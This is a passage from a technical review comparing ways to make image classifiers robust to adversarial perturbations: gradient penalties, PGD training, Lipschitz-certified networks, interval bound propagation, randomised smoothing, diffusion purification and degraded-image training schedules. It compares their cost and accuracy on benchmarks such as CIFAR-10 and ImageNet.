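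| Relative ℓ2 budget | Ordinary | Householder penalty | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty matches three-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.02, but at that budget the ordinary network still classifies 98.63% of images correctly, so a defence has little room to improve on it. The result at 0.10 is more informative, because there the penalty gains 17 points over ordinary training and three-step PGD gains 21.

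An epoch took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps. This is 8.7 times as fast as 40-step training, but only about 5% faster than the 13.4 seconds that Johnson and Rim estimate for three steps. They chose the final network from 25 random starts, and the time per epoch does not include the extra runs.

The method has been tried only on MNIST, and depth may be a greater obstacle to scaling it than input size. Each activation layer requires a separate pass through all later layers. In a 50-layer network with layers that each take the same compute, these would add up to about 25 full forward passes, though Johnson and Rim suggest the program could reduce this by sharing work between them. The derivation also assumes ReLU, while ordinary gradient penalties work much better with smooth activations.

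### Larger budgets

The main objection to penalties is that they describe the loss close to a clean input, while an attacker can move the input further. In the Householder expansion, for example, the vector v is exact for the input that produced it, but if the hidden values change from (2, −3, −4) to (2, −4, −3), the old v gives (2, −1.12, 0.84) instead of the correct (2, 0, 0).

The ImageNet experiment also supports the objection. The penalised and PGD-trained Swin networks had the same average gradient length and almost the same curvature at clean images, yet the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was 4.5 points higher at 4/255. Along the path from a clean image to an attacked one, the gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised network. The penalty had flattened the loss more at the images than in the region around them. Computing the penalty on images with added random noise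 raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

One reply is that robustness declines gradually. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested budgets up to 32/255 with 100 PGD steps, and the gap between the two networks' accuracies never reached ten points. This is weak support at the largest budgets, where both accuracies approach zero and the gap has to close. The result at 4/255 is more persuasive, since that is the standard ImageNet budget and the loss could easily have been too nonlinear for a first-order penalty to work.

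Another reply is to search for the places where the linear approximation fails, as Qin and colleagues do. But this restores part of the inner loop, and larger budgets need a longer search. On ImageNet at 16/255, they used ten steps and reached 6.1% robust accuracy, about the same as PGD training's 6.3%. Their clean accuracy was lower, at 51.2% compared with 64.1% for PGD training.

Johnson and Rim question whether large budgets should matter, since interest in adversarial examples began with changes too small to notice. Qin and colleagues make a similar point about a budget of 16/255, at which their attack erased the kerb beside a bobsled and added faint objects to the white background. Such visible changes are a good reason to give less weight to results at 16/255, but they do not excuse weaknesses at 4/255, where changes are much harder to see.

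Larger inputs make the objection more serious because, as with single-step training, the linear approximation must hold over a longer distance. The Swin result shows that the approximation can hold well enough at 224 pixels, but none of these studies trained the same network at several resolutions to see whether the gap to PGD widens as inputs grow. The evidence for long signals comes from related penalties, such as one on the ratio of noise to signal in electrocardiogram classifiers.

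## The case for built-in bounds

Neither sensitivity penalties nor PGD training can guarantee that a network resists every perturbation within the budget. Several groups therefore build or train networks so that a short calculation proves a limit on how much the outputs can change. If the limit is low enough, it proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given input. This proof, called a certificate, holds against any later attack within that budget. Training can also use the limit instead of an attack, which removes the inner loop.

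### A certificate from the gap between outputs

If a network has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation δ to its input moves its output vector by at most L‖δ‖₂. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L. For example, if one layer lengthens a change by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 1.5, together they lengthen it by at most a factor of 3. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. Most activation functions have a constant of 1.

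To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the gap between the highest output and the runner-up. The shortest way is to lower one and raise the other by half the gap each, which moves the output vector by the gap divided by √2. The prediction therefore cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$C(x)=\frac{F_{\text{top}}(x)-F_{\text{second}}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network with L = 1 gives "cat" an output of 0.90, "dog" 0.55 and every other class less. The gap is 0.35, so the certified radius is 0.35/√2 ≈ 0.247. Researchers usually report results at ℓ2 budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424). This prediction is certified only at the first. With L = 3, the radius would be 0.082, which is below all three budgets.

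The certificate proves that the prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated budget.

A large gap is useful only if the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

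### Orthogonal layers

The product of the layer constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is 4, which makes the certified radius a quarter of what the true constant would give.

Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product of the layers' constants. The activations should preserve length too. ReLU shortens vectors by setting negative values to zero, whereas taking absolute values or sorting the values in each pair preserves their length.

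An ordinary weight update would destroy orthogonality. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep it:

- A penalty can pull the weights back towards orthogonality, though it usually gets them only close.
- A formula can turn unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ, where A is any square matrix.
- The optimiser can move only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

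The formula adds work to every training pass, although *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the overhead as limited. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the third approach and adds at most five matrix multiplications per update for each weight matrix. Convolutions are harder to constrain, and some methods need a Fourier transform in every layer. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of the image features, which preserve length exactly.

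Training must also widen the gaps, since a network with L = 1 can still have certificates close to zero. One suitable loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon - M(x,y)\big),$$

where M is the output for the correct class minus the highest other output. The loss reaches zero when the network classifies the example correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Training with this loss takes no more passes than ordinary training.

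### Passing intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes limits for one input at a time. It starts with the range that an ℓ∞ attacker can reach, from x − ε to x + ε for every input value, and works out the range of every neuron in turn. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) writes this in terms of the centre and the width of each range. If a layer's inputs have centres μ and half-widths r, its outputs have

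$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is then applied to the lower and upper limits separately. At the last layer, IBP takes the lowest possible output for the correct class and the highest possible output for every other class. Training minimises the loss on these worst outputs. If the correct class still wins, the input has a certificate.

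Each linear layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, so a training update takes about as much computation as two forward and two backward passes. Ten-step PGD training takes eleven of each. A more direct way of computing the bounds takes four multiplications per layer. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which puts intervals around weights instead of inputs, also gives an upper limit of four times the ordinary computation. Like PGD's, these counts don't depend on the input dimension d.

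IBP's weakness is that its intervals become too wide. Let x₁ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. A first layer computes their sum, which lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and their difference x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. A second layer adds these two results, and IBP gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4. But the result is 2x₁, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. IBP's upper bound is too high because it combines the highest sum, which needs x₂ = 0.5, with the highest difference, which needs x₂ = 0.3.

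The error compounds with depth and grows faster in wider layers. In a stack of linear layers with n neurons each and random weights of size 1/√n, every layer multiplies the interval widths by about √n. The true range grows by that factor only once, because the combined weights of several layers are still about 1/√n in size. With 100 neurons per layer, the intervals are about ten times too wide after two layers and a hundred times too wide after three. With 400 neurons, each layer after the first multiplies the error by about twenty. Training on the intervals counteracts this by favouring weights that keep the intervals narrow, but this restriction lowers clean accuracy.

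Tighter limits usually produce worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that tighter limits make the training loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

### Bringing back an attack

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss, while a PGD attack underestimates it when the attack misses the worst perturbation. Recent methods therefore combine them. SABR runs an attack and then propagates intervals only for a small box around the point it finds, which reduces the accumulated error. MTL-IBP adds a weighted PGD loss to a weighted IBP loss. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, also runs an attack, and trains the network so that its predictions on the attacked image match those of a PGD-trained "teacher" network on the clean image.

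The table shows the clean and certified accuracies that Melis and colleagues report on CIFAR-10. SortNet uses no attack. Its special neurons give it a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
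| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

Adding an attack raised certified accuracy by up to nine points at a perturbation size of 2/255. At 8/255, it raised certified accuracy by about half a point and clean accuracy by four to six points.

The methods that achieve these gains no longer save computation. With ten attack steps, MTL-IBP would need the equivalent of about 13 forward and backward passes per update, more than PGD training. AD-CERT also needs a teacher already trained with PGD.

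The combined losses no longer cover the whole budget, so a separate program called a verifier has to certify the network. The verifier splits the problem into smaller cases until it finds a proof or runs out of time, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with network size. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

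### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

The next table compares PGD-trained networks with certifiably trained ones of the same seven-layer design. The first three pairs come from Melis and colleagues. The last pair, from De Palma, uses ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 pixels per side. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the network to match a PGD-trained teacher's internal features.

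| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 73.55% | 41.99% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
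| ImageNet at 64 pixels, 1/255 | PGD | 40.30% | 25.34% | – |
| ImageNet at 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. This range is less than one point wide for AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it is usually very wide for PGD-trained networks. De Palma ran the verifier on the first 500 test images for his own PGD-trained networks. It certified 1.2% and 0.0% of them on CIFAR-10 at the two budgets, 17.4% on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.0% on downscaled ImageNet. Those networks may well be robust on many more images, but the verifier couldn't prove it in the time allowed.

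With the same network, training for provable robustness gives lower accuracy than adversarial training, by two to seven points under attack and seven to twenty points on clean inputs. The gap is wider when adversarial training can use a better network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy in these comparisons is SortNet's 40.39%, while the best accuracies under AutoAttack on RobustBench are 58.09% without extra images and 73.71% with synthetic ones.

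For ℓ2 budgets, LipNeXt has the best recent results. On CIFAR-10, a version with 256 million parameters reached 85.0% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. With synthetic training images and twice as many parameters, clean accuracy rose to 92.7% and certified accuracies to 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8%. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other certified networks, so these results don't show how accurate PGD training would be at the same budgets.

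On ImageNet, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) presented the first useful certificates that do not rely on random sampling. Its network, LiResNet, is the first row of this table:

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
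| BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt improves clean accuracy more than certified accuracy. Its largest version has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a percentage point higher, though it uses no synthetic images.

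Training is fast for networks of this size. On eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet without synthetic images. Certifying an image takes a single forward pass, compared with thousands for randomised smoothing, which estimates a certificate from noisy copies of the image.

A certificate can also be wrong because of an error in the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for more images than that percentage allows. The standard method for estimating a layer's largest singular value is a common source of error. It approaches the value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified distance too large.

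### Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞

Since an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only r/√d. The table shows what this means for input values from 0 to 1.

| Input | ℓ∞ budget covered by an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 4.6/255 | 0.87 |
| 224-pixel colour image | 0.66/255 | 6.1 |
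| 48-second, 12-lead electrocardiogram | 0.48/255 | 8.4 |

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ is tolerable on CIFAR-10 at small budgets. At an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which covers an ℓ∞ budget of 1.95/255, LipNeXt with synthetic images certifies 55.8% of images. AD-CERT, which trains directly for ℓ∞, certifies 65.08% at 2/255 but has much lower clean accuracy. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. On 224-pixel photographs, the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, while LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at a radius of 1. Researchers have also proposed Lipschitz bounds for electrocardiogram classifiers, but an ℓ2 certificate for a long recording would lose even more in conversion.

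Certified ℓ2 radii could grow with the input and offset the loss from √d. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels per side by copying pixels multiplies all ℓ2 distances between images by seven. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 could then have output gaps seven times as large, and its ℓ∞ certificates would stay the same size because √d also grows by a factor of seven. Real high-resolution photographs might allow some of this growth, but published radii on ImageNet are far too small to make up for the larger √d. Alternatively, a network can have a small Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm, as SortNet does. The certified radius is then the output gap divided by 2L, with no factor of √d. However, SortNet's certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is 18.18% at a radius of 1/255, ten points below AD-CERT's.

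### Does the constraint make networks too simple?

Johnson and Rim object that limiting every layer restricts a network more than robustness requires. A network could be insensitive overall even if some layers amplify changes, provided later layers cancel them, but a layerwise limit rules out such networks. They argue that this excess restriction reduces expressivity, the range of functions the network can represent. The choice of activation can reduce it further. For example, a ReLU network with norm-constrained layers cannot represent even the absolute value function without shrinking its gradient somewhere.

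In reply, Brau and colleagues cite proofs that limiting each layer need not exclude any function that the overall limit allows. Networks that sort their activations in small groups can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, if the layers satisfy ℓ∞ constraints. ReLU networks with residual connections and an ℓ2 constant of 1 can do the same. Both proofs apply to networks with a single output, and neither shows that training will find a good approximation or how large the network must be.

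Experiments suggest that network size partly limits certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set also raises certified accuracy, by about five points.

The constraint also rules out some of the best designs for large images. Standard transformer attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, while the Swin transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with three PGD steps reached 77.20% and resisted attacks at a much larger budget. For photographs of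 this size, built-in bounds remove the inner loop but still greatly reduce clean accuracy.

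## The case for noise and denoising

Built-in bounds reduce clean accuracy because they restrict the network. Random noise can produce certificates for a network of any design. The defender runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Training needs no attack, so an update takes no more passes than in ordinary training, but each prediction takes far more. Another approach puts a separate denoiser in front of a classifier not trained for robustness.

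### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise η has standard deviation σ in every input value, and g returns the class that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

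$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change g's prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

In the two-class case of the proof, suppose an attacker moves the input by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the top class probability p_A before the move, the one whose probability drops the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability for the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof assumes nothing about the network, and no one can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

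Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

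Suppose σ is 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower limit is 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is 1.265, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius.

The number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same answer:

| Copies, all with the same answer | Largest certified radius | With σ = 0.5 |
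|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

A thousand times as much computation therefore increases the largest possible radius only about two and a half times.

The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which differ greatly from ordinary training images. Cohen and colleagues therefore added fresh Gaussian noise to the images during training. Their 50-layer ImageNet network had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

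Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies of the photograph, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. With so few votes, the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000. An attacker can't change the smoothed classifier's answer with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, but may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program often abstains.

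### How much noise a large input needs

As with the built-in bounds, an ℓ2 radius of R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. The example's radius of 0.63 covers 2.9/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 on a 224-pixel photograph. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms.

Changing the kind of noise does not remove the problem for ℓ∞ attacks. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each input value, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞, 1/p is zero, so the radius shrinks as 1/√d, making it seven times smaller for a 224-pixel photograph than for a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. For uniform noise within a cube, the limit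 shrinks faster, as 1/d.

The best shape of noise depends on the attack. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) identifies it as the Wulff crystal, an energy-minimising shape from physics. For ℓ1 attacks, this is a cube. Choosing the right shape gives larger certificates in difficult cases, but it cannot stop certificates for ℓ∞ attacks from shrinking as the input dimension d grows.

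*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a noise distribution protects every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size ε, its variance must be at least proportional to dε² in 99% of the pixels. Without the constant and a factor for the gap between the top two scores, the minimum standard deviation is ε√d. At the usual budgets, this is 1.7 times the full pixel range for CIFAR-10 and 6.1 times for 224-pixel photographs. Blum and colleagues conclude that on large enough images the noise would drown out the useful information.

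Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose someone enlarges an image from 56 to 224 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block. A network can average the 16 noisy values in each block, which reduces the noise fourfold. It can therefore handle four times as much noise, and its ℓ2 radius can be four times as large. Since √d has also grown fourfold, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This is compatible with the theorems, because the 1/√d decline assumes a fixed noise level. The disagreement is about whether the content of real photographs survives noise that grows with √d.

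Certified radii for ℓ2 attacks don't have to shrink as the input dimension d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d and calls this a curse of dimensionality. But the limit multiplies that factor by the radius of a ball that holds nearly all of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is about σ√d, so the limit stays near 5σ at every input size.

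### Denoising before the vote

Cohen and colleagues still had to train a network on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a downloaded image classifier and a downloaded diffusion model, without training either further. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise of every strength. It normally generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

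For each noisy copy, the method works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input.
2. Find the diffusion step that corresponds to this amount of noise. At each step the model expects the image multiplied by √α plus noise with variance 1 − α, so the matching step has σ² = (1 − α)/α. If σ is 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, α is 0.8.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α and run the denoiser once.
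4. Classify the result.

The denoiser and the classifier together act as the base classifier f, so the vote and the radius formula apply unchanged. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet with Cohen and colleagues' results. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| ℓ2 radius | Network trained on noise, 2019 | Denoiser and ordinary classifier, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
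| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Part of the improvement comes from a better classifier, which was trained on additional data and had 88.6% accuracy on clean photographs. The samples of 500 and 1,000 test images leave margins of error of three to four points. Both methods are still well ahead of the built-in bounds at a radius of 1, where the largest LipNeXt network had 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. However, LipNeXt needs only one pass to produce a certificate, and its certificates don't depend on sampling.

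Denoising loses its advantage at large radii. At a radius of 3, the best earlier method reached 23.4%, ten points more than denoising. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model generates new content that sometimes belongs to another class. The usual sequence of small denoising steps made this worse, because every step adds new noise and the model generates more details. A sampler that adds no noise between steps did better than a single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each copy.

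The same experiments give a rough test of how much more noise a large photograph can tolerate. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy fell by 21 points on CIFAR-10, from 97.9% to 77.0%, and by 12 points on ImageNet. With σ = 1.0, it fell by 29 points on ImageNet. Larger photographs do seem to tolerate more noise, but less than twice as much in this comparison, since doubling the noise on ImageNet did more harm than σ = 0.5 did on CIFAR-10. If tolerance grew with √d, a 224-pixel photograph would tolerate seven times as much noise as a CIFAR-10 image. The true difference may be larger than measured here, because the two datasets were tested with different models and telling a thousand classes apart requires finer detail.

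Each certificate takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, one A100 processor handled 825 noisy copies a second, so a certificate with 100,000 copies took about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate would take about eight minutes if that figure is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each copy. The shorter time is more plausible, since they certified 1,000 photographs at three noise levels.

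### Purifying the input

A defender who doesn't need a certificate can skip the vote. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model in many small steps, and classifies the result. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes so that the denoiser removes both. The paper reports large improvements over earlier defences under several strong attacks, but also that purification is too slow for real-time use because the time it takes grows with the number of steps.

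Without a certificate, the evidence that a defense is robust consists of failed attacks, and diffusion purifiers are unusually hard to attack well. Computing an exact input gradient means backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The purifier also draws new noise on each run, so the attack has to average gradients over many draws. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another purifier, averages over 20 draws and tests on only 512 images to limit computation.

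Researchers often avoided computing the exact gradient by using BPDA. The attack runs the real purifier forwards but, when computing gradients, treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works well for blurring or JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean image. A diffusion purifier alters even clean images considerably, so the approximate gradient often points the wrong way and the defence looks stronger than it is.

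*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaced the shortcut with gradients from a version of the denoising process that takes fewer, longer steps. The purifier GDMP kept 24.06% accuracy under this attack, 51.53 points less than its published result against BPDA. PGD with averaged gradients was more effective against purifiers than AutoAttack, so a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that a purifier is robust.

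DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell in later evaluations. The original paper reported 71.29%, the 2023 evaluation measured 51.13%, and a better attack in *ADBM* (2024) lowered this to 45.83%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a further test that controlled the purifier's randomness, in which robustness fell to 16.8%. That figure may be too pessimistic, because a purifier in use would draw fresh noise that an attacker can't predict. But it suggests that much of the remaining protection comes from randomness rather than from removing the perturbation.

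Some of these tests are unreliable because their samples are small. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weak purifier with only nine denoising steps, few enough to compute exact gradients, and measured a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 PGD iterations. That figure comes from 64 images, nine of which were still classified correctly. The attack ran for two days on two A100 processors, each handling 16 images a day.

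Checkpointing can reduce the memory an attack needs by keeping only some activations and recomputing the others when the backward pass needs them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used checkpointing to attack purifiers for AI agents that read web pages at full resolution. Continuing the attack to 180 iterations lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, with wide margins of error because the check used 20 pages. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker could turn any page almost uniformly grey, yet the two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy. Either guessing accounts for most of that accuracy or the attack was still missing successful perturbations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also combines exact gradients with control over the noise, and describes purifiers as particularly vulnerable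 when attackers compute gradients accurately.

### When the saving runs out

Adversarial training adds computation once, whereas voting and purification add it to every prediction. For a given network, the number of predictions at which the two are equal follows from counting passes. Training on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs for 100 epochs with three PGD steps adds 384 million forward passes and as many backward passes. A vote over 100 copies adds 99 forward passes to each prediction. If a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, the totals are as follows:

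| Method at prediction time | Predictions that use up the saving from 3-step PGD | From 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 100 copies | 7.8 million | 26 million |
| Certificate from 10,000 copies | 77,000 | 256,000 |
| Certificate from 100,000 copies | 7,700 | 26,000 |

A denoiser reduces these numbers further because every copy must also pass through it. The diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used for ImageNet has 552 million parameters, more than the classifier that follows it.

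Voting loses its advantage sooner when compared with faster adversarial training. Wong and colleagues trained a 50-layer ImageNet network with single-step attacks in 48 processor-hours. Assuming similar hardware, that is enough time for about 1.2 million smoothed predictions at 0.15 seconds each, or about 1,600 certificates at 110 seconds each.

Input size does not directly change the break-even point, because a larger image slows every pass in both training and prediction. It matters indirectly if a defender needs more noise and more noisy copies for larger images to keep the same ℓ∞ protection. Extra processors can reduce the delay, though not the total computation, by classifying the noisy copies at the same time, but a purifier has to run its denoising steps one after another.

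Voting therefore suits a system that makes relatively few predictions, or one that needs certificates only for important cases. Denoised smoothing also requires a good diffusion model for the type of input. Such models exist for photographs, but for other inputs someone may have to train one first, and that training alone could cancel the saving.

### Degraded images during training

The "developmental visual diet" adds no computation at prediction time, because the trained network takes ordinary images as input. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Lu, Thorat and colleagues start training on blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless images and gradually improve them, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25.

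The method changes three properties of each training image:

- **Acuity.** A Gaussian blur represents poor eyesight. For a 224-pixel image, its width falls from about 9 pixels at a newborn's acuity of 20/600 to 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity.
- **Contrast.** The program splits the image into spatial frequencies and deletes those with too little power. The threshold falls with age.
- **Colour.** The image starts as greyscale and gradually takes on its full colours.

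The aim was to make networks recognise objects by shape, as people do, instead of by texture. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, adults choose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard 50-layer network did so 34% of the time. A balanced version of the new method raised this to 83% but lost 4.3 points of ordinary accuracy. Contrast had the largest effect, raising the preference for shape to 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blur. It also contributed most to robustness, perhaps because adversarial changes are themselves weak signals that a network trained this way learns to ignore.

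Lu and colleagues tested the network with three gradient attacks: FGSM, PGD, and FGM, which follows the gradient instead of its signs. Under the largest perturbations tested, accuracy rose from 17% to 40% against FGSM, from 11% to 39% against PGD, and from 13% to 32% against FGM. They also count Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise as black-box attacks, although random noise isn't designed to exploit a network's weaknesses. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the network was about twice as accurate as adversarially trained ones.

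The study tested FGSM and PGD attacks only at budgets up to 0.001, and it did not use AutoAttack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, and about a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The results are therefore good evidence that the training schedule improves on ordinary training under tiny perturbations, but they do not show that the schedule can replace PGD training at the usual budgets.

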